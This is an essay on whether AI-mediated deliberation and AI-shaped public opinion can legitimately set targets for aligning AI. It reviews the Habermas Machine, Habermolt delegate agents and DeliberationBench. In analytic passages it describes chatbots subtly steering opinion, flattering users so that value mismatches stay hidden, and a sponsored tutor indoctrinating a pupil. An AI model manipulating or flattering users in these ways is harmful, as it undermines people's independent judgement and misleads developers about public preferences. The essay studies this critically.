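AI could make deliberation quicker and cheaper by doing the mediator's work. The most thoroughly tested system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Google DeepMind researchers describe it in Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. A group of about five people goes through these steps:

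1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, with reasons, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election, using a voting rule that prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote.
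5. The group members rank the leading statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner. The system then writes revised statements, the group ranks them, and everyone chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

Each question takes about 15 minutes. The participants never talk to one another, and they know that an algorithm writes the statements. An ordinary reward model blends everyone's judgments into a single score for each answer, whereas the model in the third step keeps each person's predicted preferences separate until the vote. In tests with parts of the system removed, the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

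The experiments involved 5,734 UK adults. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group to mediate. The other five preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators had training and a bonus for winning, but they were not professionals and could not revise their statements after critiques. The machine's statements were also longer, at about 126 words to 105. Longer statements were more popular, but participants still agreed more with the machine's after the researchers adjusted for length.

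A separate panel of 155 people rated the machine's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The machine's advantage over amateurs seems real but modest, and it may come more from good writing than from fairness.

### Less division, and more weight for the minority

The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's. A group of five that splits 3–2 scores 60 − 40 = 20 points, and one that splits 4–1 scores 60. On average, the score rose by about 8 points after people used the machine, equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth group. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous on a question rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

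In a comparison experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and they were as divided afterward as before. Opinions did seem to converge when a human mediator's statement won, so writing and judging a shared statement may matter more than having an AI write it.

Tessler and colleagues also estimated how strongly each side's opinions influenced the group statements. They converted the texts into positions on a line between "agree" and "disagree" and looked at where the statements fell. The minority made up 29 per cent of a group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent after the critiques.

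People's own opinions, however, tended to move toward the majority. The majority grew in about 30 per cent of the discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. A minority could therefore gain influence over the final statement while losing members. Checking only whether the statement mentioned dissenters would not reveal that loss.

### A citizens' assembly with the same mediator

The researchers then held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Over three weekly sessions in spring 2023, small groups discussed the same nine questions with the machine's help. On five of them, opinion tended to move in the same direction across groups.

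| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The statistical evidence was strong for prisons and asylum but weaker for the other three. Views on Brexit did not change. Support for easier asylum rules rose from a minority to a slim majority, so the same people would give a developer who adopted majority positions a different target after three hours of discussion.

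The assembly had no expert testimony or fact-finding, so the changes came from people's own thinking, one another's arguments, or the AI's statements. To check for AI bias, the researchers tested whether groups moved further towards a position when the AI's statements favoured it more than the group's own opinions did. They found no significant relationship and concluded that AI bias did not explain the changes.

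This conclusion is stronger than the test allows. The estimated relationship was positive, and the margin of error includes both zero and an effect more than twice as large as the estimate. The test also relies on differences between statements, so it could have missed a slight lean towards shorter prison terms if all the statements about prisons shared it. Every group in the assembly used the machine, so there was no comparison group to show whether the new opinions were independent of it.

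The results also don't show whether the new opinions lasted, because the researchers surveyed people only immediately before and after the discussions. Most of the effect of a persuasive AI conversation fades within months. Opinions that people reach through discussion may last longer, but only a later survey could confirm this.

### Trusting the machine for the wrong reasons

Some critics doubt that agreement reached through the machine means what its developers think it does. The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised one such doubt in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to *Letter in Science (2025)*, a summary by MINT Lab, a research group on AI and political philosophy, Cohen and Kugelberg worry that participants see the machine as objective because they misunderstand design choices such as its ranking method. Participants might then accept a statement partly because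 they think a neutral machine has worked out the fair answer.

Researchers could test this by showing people the same statement and telling some that an AI wrote it and others that a person did. In their 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues mostly discuss the opposite problem, that people may distrust even algorithms that perform well. They suggest explaining how the system works and letting participants see and correct its predictions about them. If Cohen and Kugelberg are right, clear explanations might make people less willing to agree, but any remaining agreement would have a better basis.

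In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that deliberation built into the machine overemphasises agreement, confines participation to a private space, and reduces people's role to producing and evaluating opinions. In an ordinary discussion, Ana might ask Cara why she dislikes weekend closures, hear about her deliveries, and realise that they matter to her as well. With the machine, each of them writes alone and the AI decides what to pass on, so they miss much of the process by which people work out together what they want.

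The developers conceded part of this in their original paper, where they wrote that private mediation gives up body language and the chance to build relationships. In their later assessment, they added that privacy also has advantages, because people may be more honest when nobody can judge them. They also pointed out that common ground need not be a shared opinion, since a group could agree on a statement of exactly what its members disagree about and then vote.

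### Would the losing side accept the result?

Lazar and Manuali (2024) make the most general criticism in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, arguing that democratic procedures need to give the losers a reason to accept defeat. Anyone can understand a majority vote, but someone who loses because of a language model's output can't inspect or repeat the decision. Powerful groups would also have a motive to manipulate the model.

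This objection applies only partly to the Habermas Machine. Its voting rule is explicit, and participants vote on the leading statements. But they can't see how the language model produced the statements, or whether it predicted their rankings correctly when it eliminated the other candidate statements. Tessler and colleagues cite Lazar and Manuali on this point and accept that no model will predict people's preferences perfectly. They are particularly concerned that the predictions may be worse for people who write in non-standard English, whose preferences would then be misrepresented more often.

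Lazar and Manuali also suspect that popular AI-written statements may just be vague enough to hide disagreement. Tessler and colleagues found the statements informative in small groups, but they warn that a system that seeks approval from very large groups might produce bland ones. They propose working in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine could find common ground at each table, then repeat the process with groups of ten tables and finally with all of them. Participants could inspect the statements at each stage, which would help them notice if a view held by one person at every table, and so by 100 people, disappeared in the first round.

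A harder problem is that people in experiments have little to lose. Lazar and Manuali compare them to jurors, who calmly discuss questions that mostly don't affect them directly, and think almost any form of democracy would look good under such conditions. Tessler and colleagues agree that it is an open question whether people would take part in good faith if real decisions depended on the outcome. The machine relies on people writing what they really think. Since critiques increased the minority's weight, participants who used the machine regularly might learn to exaggerate their objections.

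Lazar and Manuali see little harm in using language models to help the public design chatbots, because they consider the stakes much lower than in governing a country. This argument is less convincing if chatbots also influence opinions on the same political questions that Lazar and Manuali want to protect.

### A chatbot that helps people prepare

AI could also help people think before a discussion without taking part in it. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), Li, Qian and colleagues tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three proposals: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people to work, study or volunteer to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting police use live facial recognition in public.

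Before the discussion, one group of participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that helped them state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. Its instructions barred it from taking sides but let it raise an opposing consideration if that seemed helpful. A second group answered similar questions alone in writing, and a third watched an unrelated video. All participants then had a ten-minute text discussion without AI.

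Discussions were better after people had talked to the chatbot, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with the video and 0.27 compared with writing alone. The improvement was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed. The language model that ran the chatbot also graded the discussions, so it could have graded arguments in its own style more highly. Its grades agreed well with those of another model and with human checks of 108 messages.

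The chatbot mainly affected when people changed their minds. During the reflection stage, 30 per cent of its users changed their rating of the proposal, compared with 23 per cent of those who wrote alone and 17 per cent of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, the average change was about three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale in every condition. Opinion moved against facial recognition and the Medicaid requirement by about a third of a point and stayed the same on broadcasting. The direction of change did not differ between conditions.

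During the discussion, the gap between the two most distant members of each group narrowed by an average of 0.56 points after the chatbot, 0.45 after writing and 0.37 after the video. Each change was statistically significant, but the reported tests don't compare the conditions with one another, so the chatbot's apparent advantage could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues take the equal amounts of change as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer people. But these amounts ignore direction, so they would also be equal if one group moved a point towards a proposal and another moved a point away from it. The lack of a difference in direction is better evidence because it makes a strong push towards one side unlikely. It also comes from the kind of comparison that the citizens' assembly lacked.

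A smaller push could easily have gone unnoticed because each proposal had only about 130 people in each condition. If the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of one point, a difference between conditions in the average change would usually look like chance if it were less than about a quarter of a point, or about 4 per cent of the scale's length. In the earlier example about medical questions, a 3-point change in support was enough to replace one principle in a constitution with another.

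The experiment also can't rule out influence that makes people more alike without moving the average. If a chatbot nudged supporters and opponents equally towards the middle, opinion would converge and its overall direction would stay the same. Fair discussion would produce the same pattern. Li and colleagues warn that even a carefully designed neutral chatbot could subtly steer public opinion, and that their results don't apply to ordinary commercial chatbots, which are built to answer questions.

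### Sending an AI to deliberate for you

In all these experiments, people still had to spend time reading and writing. Habermolt, a public website described in *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), lets AI agents take part on people's behalf. An agent interviews its user and keeps a written profile of their views. At regular intervals, it looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that it has enough information about the user. It then submits an opinion, ranks the proposed group statements, and sometimes writes one of its own. All of this can happen without the user knowing about the discussion.

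By May 2026, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. To see whether the agents expressed what was distinctive about their users, Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average was 0.745 when agents wrote from their stored profiles and 0.649 when they first interviewed their users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words, although nearly all the agents had substantial profiles.

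Longer profiles did not make the opinions more distinctive, and opinions from agents that people ran on other software were just as alike. Low and colleagues suspect that the language models' assumptions about a topic replaced the users' views. The evidence is limited because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who agree to an interview may have more unusual views. Similar wording can also hide different positions.

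Users can correct their agents at any time, and the site sends them a weekly email that highlights an action to review. Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions through the site, only 8 had revised one. The others may have been satisfied with the opinions, or they may never have checked them. A correction doesn't show whether the agent had misrepresented the user or the user had changed their mind, perhaps after reading the group's statement. It updates the user's profile for future discussions but doesn't fix similar mistakes in past ones.

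Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement. Habermolt's own method ranked as the most representative, but its statements were not very specific about what anyone should do. The most specific method produced statements that were less likely to match the agents' opinions. Other language models made these judgments from the agents' profiles and opinions, so the ratings measure how well a statement fits the agents' account of their users, not whether the users would accept it.

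Lazar and Manuali object that delegating to AI treats people's preferences as fixed. An agent can express what its user thought at the last interview, but the user doesn't hear other participants' reasons or have to answer them, so they have little chance to learn from the discussion. The agents' positions can still change, because if the developers replaced the underlying language model, the agents might write different opinions from the same profiles. The group's statement could then change even though no user had changed their mind.

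## When do preferences shaped by AI still have authority?

If Habermolt's group statement changed only because its developers had replaced a language model, nobody could sensibly claim that the public had decided something new. It is harder to know what to think when people really have changed their minds and AI helped to change them. One argument is that such preferences can never justify what the AI does, because the reasoning would be circular:

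1. Public preferences justify an AI system's behaviour only if they are suitably independent of that system.
2. The system substantially shapes public preferences.
3. So public preferences can't justify the system's behaviour.

In *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy*, the media scholar John Wihbey (2024) argues that alignment assumes people form their values at least partly by themselves and that developers then make AI conform to those values. He calls thinking "organic" if machines haven't substantially shaped it. If AI does substantially shape people's values, alignment becomes "recursive and incoherent, i.e., AI aligning with itself", and a match between the system and the public means very little.

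In *AI and Epistemic Risk*, a conversation with the editor Justin Hendrix (2024), Wihbey described a town without a newspaper, where an entrepreneur sets up an AI that writes local news from public data. The AI highlights a school board issue, residents turn up at the next meeting pleased or angry, and the AI reports on the meeting. The residents' reactions are genuine, but the AI chose the issue they reacted to.

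Wihbey treats the first premise as a matter of logic. He presents the second as a danger, not as something that has already happened.

### How independent do preferences have to be?

The evidence so far doesn't establish the second premise for public opinion as a whole. In the experiments described earlier, a single persuasive conversation had little lasting effect. The premise can still be true for some principles, because a small shift in opinion could remove a principle that barely qualified for a constitution, though not one that nearly everyone supports.

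AI's influence on preferences is also a matter of degree. If AI has raised support for a principle from 60 to 64 per cent, as in one of the earlier retraining examples, calling a model trained on the result "AI aligning with itself" would be an exaggeration, because 60 of the 64 points would have been there without AI.

On the first premise, there are two good reasons to want independent preferences. One is that they are better evidence. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) discusses Condorcet's jury theorem, which supporters of democratic alignment could use to argue that the public is likely to be right. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority in a large group is almost certain to be right. If each voter is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 84 per cent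 of the time among 101 voters and over 99.9 per cent of the time among 1,001.

If all 1,001 voters repeat what a chatbot told them, however, the majority is right only as often as the chatbot. Even a chatbot that was right 90 per cent of the time would make the vote less reliable, although it would improve every voter's judgment. Steingrüber and Baum add that the theorem's assumptions almost never hold in real life, though weaker versions exist. They also note that the theorem requires a correct answer, and people may doubt that moral questions have one.

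The other reason is consent. A company shouldn't be able to give itself permission by producing the approval it needs. But consent doesn't require complete independence. Suppose a patient refuses an operation, then agrees to it after her doctor explains the risks of leaving the condition untreated. The doctor changed her preference, and her consent is better for it. If the doctor had influenced her just as strongly by hiding the risks of the operation, her consent would be worth much less.

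I think the first premise is false if "independent" means that the system had no effect. That requirement would also rule out most preferences formed before AI, given what Lindblom wrote about business and Elster about adaptive preferences. A more plausible premise is that preferences must be independent of *improper* influence. The second premise must then be that the system shapes preferences improperly, and measuring how far opinion has moved is not enough to establish that.

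### Is a fair procedure enough?

Another reply to the circularity argument is that authority comes from how people decide together, regardless of where their preferences came from. Steingrüber and Baum explain that reasonable people disagree deeply about what is right, and even about whether moral questions have correct answers, so developers can't justify a system's rules by proving them correct. They call this a justificatory gap. Supporters of democratic alignment hope to fill it by giving everyone affected a say, which would justify the rules politically when they can't be justified theoretically.

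Elections seem to give people's preferences authority regardless of how they formed them. A vote counts whether the voter read every manifesto or just listened to a relative, and no official checks which. If a consultation gives everyone an equal say, it's not obvious why a developer should have to check where people's opinions came from.

But elections also have rules about what happens before anyone votes. Most democracies forbid bribing or threatening voters. If the governing party controlled every television station, an accurate count wouldn't make the election fair. A fair procedure therefore includes limits on influence, so the reply leaves open which influence is improper. A company that both runs the consultation and supplies the chatbot that people ask for advice is more like the governing party than the brother-in-law.

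Steingrüber and Baum also raise what they call the bootstrapping problem. Any democratic procedure rests on assumptions, such as that votes should be equal or that discussion should include everyone. Some people could reasonably reject those assumptions, and if nothing justifies the procedure, it can't justify its results. Steingrüber and Baum don't consider this objection decisive, but AI complicates the problem because chatbots could also affect which procedures people regard as fair.

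Steingrüber and Baum think a system's rules need justification mainly because the rules may be coercive. Their examples include a car that won't go above a certain speed and an assistant that refuses to buy meat. The refusal is not coercive if the user can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop. A wide choice of differently aligned systems would therefore reduce the need for a democratic justification. They conclude that some mixture of expert judgment and public input, with safeguards against monopoly, may work best.

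Being free to leave an assistant protects users less when it changes what they want than when it refuses a request. A user who wants meat can leave an assistant that won't buy it, but if the assistant persuades her to stop wanting meat, she won't want to leave.

### Two tutors and one change of mind

Four tests could help separate acceptable from unacceptable influence: what people would have wanted without AI, what they endorse on reflection, whether the means of influence were honest and open to reasons, and whether people can still revise their views. Two invented cases show how these tests differ.

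Joan and Tom each spend a year with an AI tutor on a course about food and farming. At the start, both rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree that AI assistants should suggest meatless meals unless the user asks for meat. Both answer 30. At the end, both answer 80 and are glad to have changed their minds. Without the course, both would still answer 30.

Joan's tutor presents the best arguments on each side, has her write essays against her own view and teaches her to check claims. It also gets her to cook without meat for a month, and she comes to like the food. A company that sells meat substitutes pays for Tom's tutor and wants pupils to end up in favour. His tutor says nothing false and gives reasons for everything, but it presents evidence for only one side. It also mentions that farmers pay some of the critics, and Tom learns to ignore every critic.

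Joan was educated, while Tom was indoctrinated or something close to it. The first test, the comparison with inaction that Carroll and colleagues used, makes both changes look equally bad because each pupil is 50 points from where they would have been without AI.

Kanwal and Tran propose a more flexible version called bounded influence, which would limit both how much a person's preferences change and how fast. They suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor. If a human tutor would have brought both pupils to 75, each is only 5 points away, and a limit of 10 points would allow both changes. Other limits and comparisons give other results, but Joan and Tom always pass or fail together if the comparison is the same for both. Kanwal and Tran also accept that a world without intervention is a poor standard when people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction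 or violence.

### Being glad afterwards

Joan and Tom also pass the second test, because both approve of the change. Tom approves because the tutor succeeded.

The philosopher L. A. Paul has studied the general problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that some experiences teach people what something is like, which they couldn't have learned any other way, and also change their core preferences and goals. Falling in love for the first time can do both. *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (Friedman, 2015) quotes Paul's definition, in which a personal transformation can involve "substantially revising your core preferences". People can't fully judge such a change beforehand, because they haven't had the experience, and afterwards they judge it with the preferences it gave them.

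This is a problem for a popular policy standard, which counts an intervention as good if it makes people better off as judged by themselves. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that this standard may give no single answer for life-changing decisions, since people might be happy whatever they chose. Tom, for example, is happy at 80 but might have been just as happy at 30.

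In *Nudging for changing selves*, Richard Pettigrew (2023) considers a related problem with nudges, which steer people towards a choice without forbidding the alternatives. If a nudge leads people into an experience that changes their values, they may judge the nudge legitimate afterwards only because of that change. Pettigrew therefore looks for a test other than later approval, based on his account of how to make big decisions.

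He faced such a decision himself when he spent a long time considering whether to adopt a child. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he explains that his values at the time might favour remaining childless, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting. He argues that people in this position should treat themselves as a group of past, present and future selves with different values. In a University of Bristol summary of the project, the overall value of an option is a weighted average of its value to each self, and the main question is how to choose the weights.

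Suppose Joan's and Tom's earlier selves would each give the change −40 points and their later selves would give it +60. With equal weights, the average is +10, which counts in favour of the change. If the earlier self has 70 per cent of the weight, the average is 0.7 × (−40) + 0.3 × 60 = −10, which counts against it. The average is zero when the earlier self has 60 per cent. Weighting both selves is more careful than asking only the later one, but the scores are the same for both pupils, so no single set of weights can approve Joan's course and reject Tom's. One could give Tom's later self less weight because of how it came about, but some other test would have to establish what was wrong with how it came about.

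It might help to tell Tom who paid for the tutor and what it left out, and then ask him again. If his approval fell to 50, it had depended partly on his not knowing these facts. But he would be judging the disclosure after a year of learning to distrust critics, and might decide that the company had done him a favour.

A whole society can face the same problem. Sebo and Paul (2021), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, argue that transformative choices limit people's ability to make informed, rational and authentic plans collectively as well as individually. Developers can't learn from a survey today what the public will value after ten years of talking to chatbots. If they wait ten years to ask, respondents won't be able to judge neutrally how they came to hold their values.

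### Honest means and open minds

The third test looks more promising because the two tutors used different means, but Tom's tutor passes the simplest version of it because it told the truth and gave reasons. Accurate text can still change opinions through what it includes, as the Yale study of history summaries showed.

A stricter test is whether the influence would have changed direction if the reasons had been different. Joan's tutor would have taught a different course if the evidence had pointed the other way, while Tom's would have found other arguments for the same conclusion. I find this the most convincing distinction between education and indoctrination, but a transcript may not reveal it, because both tutors might give the same lesson word for word if the evidence were one-sided.

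One could test this by giving each tutor different evidence and seeing whether its lessons change. This is fairly easy for a factual question, such as how much pollution cattle cause, but it is less clear what different evidence would look like for how much an animal's suffering should count.

The stricter test also has a drawback, because part of Joan's own education would fail it. She came to like meatless food by cooking it, not through argument. Kanwal and Tran credit Aristotle with the idea that moral education trains desires through habit, and parents don't usually teach small children to share by presenting evidence. If every influence had to work through reasons, most of a normal upbringing would be improper.

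Under the fourth test, the authority of Joan's and Tom's preferences depends on what they can do next. Suppose both read a careful new study that weakens the case for meatless meals. Joan goes down to 65, but Tom stays at 80 because he has learned that critics are paid by farmers. The test gives the right result here, but simply measuring how much people change their minds would be a mistake. Someone who has thought hard about slavery and concluded that it is wrong has no reason to become less sure each time she reads a clever defence of it.

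People can also be too easily persuaded. If Tom's tutor had taught him to accept whatever it said, he would revise his opinion every time the company updated the tutor. A useful test would have to measure whether people respond to good reasons from sources other than the system.

Being able to revise a view doesn't make the original influence proper, just as a lie is still a lie after someone recovers from it. Before people revise the view, a developer may also have recorded it and trained the next model on it. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) recommends that AI-powered knowledge systems themselves be transparent, socially accountable, decentralised and open to revision. Openness to revision matters here because the public gains little from changing its mind if the system continues to act on the old answer.

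### Five conditions at once

Since each test fails somewhere, it is natural to combine them. Kanwal and Tran do this with five conditions on how an AI system may change people while it tries to improve their well-being. Two are bounded influence and a version of reflective endorsement, in which people must not be too dissatisfied with what happened when they judge it by their final preferences. The other three are:

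- *Inner coherence*: the system must not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values.
- *Epistemic integrity*: the factual errors behind a person's preferences must not, on average, grow.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure the system is about what someone wants, the more it should keep that person's future options open.

A test of inner coherence would favour Tom. Joan now enjoys cooking without meat but also treasures her mother's Sunday roast, and her course has left her torn between them. Tom's tutor has removed his doubts, so his preferences don't conflict. A limit on inner conflict could therefore permit his indoctrination and rule out her education.

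The epistemic integrity condition depends on which beliefs the developer measures. Tom knows more true facts about farming than he did a year ago. But if he also thinks that hardly any serious person disagrees with him, he has acquired a false belief, which the condition would detect if someone asked him about it. The condition covers only factual errors, so it can't detect a change in how much Tom thinks animals matter. Empowerment comes closest to the fourth test and is the most likely to distinguish the two pupils, although Kanwal and Tran don't give an exact formula for it.

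Requiring all five conditions makes indoctrination less likely to pass, but it also makes good teaching more likely to fail one of them. Kanwal and Tran don't claim that their list is uniquely correct, and they suggest demanding more of systems that have more influence. They leave open how to measure preferences, which comparison to use, and how much conflict, regret or influence to tolerate. Those choices would determine whether Joan's and Tom's tutors pass. The framework's main benefit is that developers who used it would have to state their choices, so other people could dispute them.

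### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) takes a more practical approach. It uses deliberative polls as an example of influence that people can accept whatever their politics, and compares how opinions change in these polls with how they change when people talk to chatbots.

They used four US polls from 2019 to 2023, with 65 proposals on twelve topics. Six of the topics, which included more than half of the proposals, were about how chatbots should behave: how human they should seem, how flexible and how predictable their answers should be, whose perspectives and which sources they should use, and whether they should personalise their answers. The other six were ranked-choice voting, rules that make voting easier or harder, targets for fossil fuel emissions, alternative energy, taxes and benefits.

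Hewitt and colleagues then recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific and randomly assigned each of them a topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Each person had a 75 per cent chance of discussing the assigned topic with the model; otherwise, they talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals on their topic before and after the conversation. In the discussions, the models were told only to keep their names and makers secret, so the experiment comes closer to ordinary use than most research on persuasion. The discussions lasted ten minutes on average.

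About 44 per cent of the people who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals. These averages ignore the direction of change and include the changes people make when they answer the same question twice, which Converse found to be large. They don't show that chatbots have more influence on opinions about chatbots than on opinions about politics.

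Hewitt and colleagues' main comparison used the average change in support for each proposal. Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot discussions, and this relationship was statistically significant for both the political and the chatbot proposals. They found no such relationship among people who had talked about travel, and concluded that discussing the issue made the difference. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds because the travel group was a third the size of the group that discussed the issue. Random error in its averages was therefore about 1.7 times as large and could more easily hide a relationship.

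Disagreement shrank in the deliberative polls but not after the chatbot discussions. The spread of opinions fell by 0.13 points in the polls and grew by about 0.1 after the discussions, although that growth was not clearly different from the growth in the travel group. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and stayed about the same after the discussions. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more often than political opponents do, but they didn't test this.

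### Results by model

The six models had very similar effects. Opinions differed significantly between models on only one topic, emissions targets, and that difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for running twelve tests. But with only about 43 people per model on each topic, the experiment could have missed moderate differences.

People found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most of these measures. But the models had very similar effects on opinion, so these ratings would have been a poor guide to how much each model influenced users.

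The similarity also matters for the circularity argument, because the argument can then apply even if a company's own chatbot has too few users to influence public preferences. If all the popular chatbots push opinion in roughly the same direction, the company will be training its system on preferences that its competitors have shaped in much the same way as its own chatbot would have.

### Does a match make the influence legitimate?

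Hewitt and colleagues call their benchmark procedural because it doesn't require agreement on which opinions are right, but it measures where people's opinions end up. Suppose a deliberative poll moved support for meatless meals from 30 to 60. Joan and Tom both moved in the same direction as the poll, so neither tutor would look suspicious by this measure. A chatbot could also match the polls by making false claims that happened to push people the same way.

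A correlation can also miss a constant bias. Support for three proposals might change by 2, 0 and −1 points in a poll, and by 3, 1 and 0 points after people talk to a chatbot. The changes would be perfectly correlated, even though the chatbot had added a point of support to every proposal. The earlier examples of repeated retraining showed how much damage such a bias can do.

Hewitt and colleagues regard a match as only initial evidence that influence is acceptable, and accept that chatbots may change minds by different means. They also warn developers not to train models to reproduce the polls' results. The views of people in a deliberative poll carry weight because those people have heard opponents and questioned experts. If a chatbot were trained to lead its users to the same conclusions, they would reach them without that deliberation.

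A mismatch doesn't prove that influence was improper either. Poll organisers choose what goes into the briefing materials, and a chatbot might provide information that the participants never heard. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences one by one, especially where the developer stands to gain. One of their proposals is that chatbots should use people's online activity to personalise conversations. If support for it fell in a deliberative poll but rose among people who discussed it with a company's chatbot, the company would need to explain the difference. The benchmark seems more useful for raising such suspicions than for dispelling them.

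It will also need new polls. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and some other subjects because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll, and they expect many of their remaining questions to go out of date soon. Participants in the next polls will probably have already used chatbots for years.

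## What could keep the target under public control?

Before long, developers won't be able to recruit a public that AI has never influenced. They can still decide how often to consult people, who runs the consultations, and how strongly their chatbots influence people's views between them. Some of these choices make the target more stable and others make it more independent of AI, but sometimes improving one weakens the other.

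### How often to ask

Suppose 60 per cent of people support a principle when a developer first asks, and something then pushes support up by 2 points a year. People start each year from their latest opinion, as in one of the earlier retraining examples, and the chatbot pulls them halfway back to the position it was trained on. After ten years, the target depends heavily on the developer's timetable for retraining the chatbot.

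| Consultation | Target after ten years |
|---|---|
| Every year | 80% |
| Every two years | 75% |
| Every five years | 68% |
| Never again | 60% |

Consulting the public less often slows changes in the target, because the chatbot holds people near the old answer between rounds. This helps if the push comes from a bias in the chatbot, which yearly consultation would turn into 20 points of apparent public demand. But if people are learning something, such as that a common painkiller damages the kidneys, only yearly consultation keeps up with what they learn. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so no timetable can exclude the effects of bias while still admitting those of learning.

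A fixed target also hides the need to update it. In the last row, public opinion itself stops at 64 per cent, so a survey after ten years would suggest that little had changed.

User satisfaction is not a reliable signal for an update either. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, people use an assistant less when it misrepresents their values, but sycophancy makes the mismatch harder to notice. With the paper's default settings, a mismatch of 0.5 would reduce use to 29 per cent if people noticed it fully. If sycophancy hid nine-tenths of the mismatch's effect, use would fall only to 88 per cent.

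Tomašev and colleagues found that updating faster can partly prevent lock-in, but they warn that in practice it could make a system oscillate. For example, a developer who retrained after every news story might train the model on a week of outrage and then on the reaction to it.

In another simulation, the assistant reduced its influence on its user when her values lagged behind a sudden change in her circumstances. This was not enough on its own, because the assistant kept its old picture of her and later pulled her values back towards it. The method worked better when the assistant also learned faster during the change. But it requires knowing how far her values are from those that would suit her, and real systems could only estimate this from indirect signals.

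Updating facts and values on different timetables would be more practical. Under Konya and colleagues' division of labour, experts could revise a rule about painkillers as soon as new trial results came out, while the public voted on objectives every four years. Short-lived influence would then be less likely to change the objectives. But a steady bias could still build up over four years, and the experts would have more power between votes.

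A document can also stay current for longer if it leaves room for judgment. Anthropic's 2026 constitution contrasts predictable rules, which cannot anticipate every situation, with judgment, which can adapt. Tomašev and colleagues think a constitution that favours judgment should cope better with changing circumstances. But a more open text also leaves more of its interpretation to the model.

### Measuring what AI changed

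A comparison between people with more and less exposure to AI can show how much of a change in opinion AI caused. Suppose support for referring medical questions to a doctor rises from 54 to 60 per cent among regular chatbot users, and from 48 to 50 per cent among people who hardly use chatbots. The estimated effect is

(60 − 54) − (50 − 48) = 6 − 2 = 4 points

This method is called difference-in-differences. The groups don't have to start at the same level, but the estimate is right only if support would have changed by the same amount in both groups without AI. People who avoid chatbots may be older or more suspicious of technology, so they may react differently to the same news. Earlier surveys provide a partial check. If support among the first group was already rising 1 point faster over a similar period, a better estimate would be 3 points.

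The surveys also have to be large. With a separate sample of 1,000 people for each of the four percentages, the margin of error on the 4-point estimate is about 6 points either way. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 10,000 people per sample.

A panel, which questions the same people each time, usually needs fewer participants than new samples would, because lasting differences between people cancel out. It also shows when many people have changed sides even though the average has stayed steady. But people drop out of panels, and repeated questions may make those who stay think about the subject more than the public does.

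Staggered deployment avoids comparing groups that already differ. A company could give a new model to half of its users, chosen by lottery, three months before the others, and survey both halves just before the second release. However, this would measure only the difference between the new model's effect on opinion and the old one's. If both models shift opinion by 4 points in the same direction, the estimated difference is zero. Three months may also be too short for some effects to build up, and a longer delay would make half the users wait longer for any improvements.

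All these comparisons become less informative as AI spreads. If the users in the first example talk to the comparison group and pass on 1 point of their change, the comparison group rises by 3 points instead of 2, and the estimate falls from 4 to 3. If half of the comparison group encounters the same influence directly, through search summaries or software at work, the estimate falls to 2. If everyone does, the estimate falls to zero, even though the influence on the public is then at its greatest.

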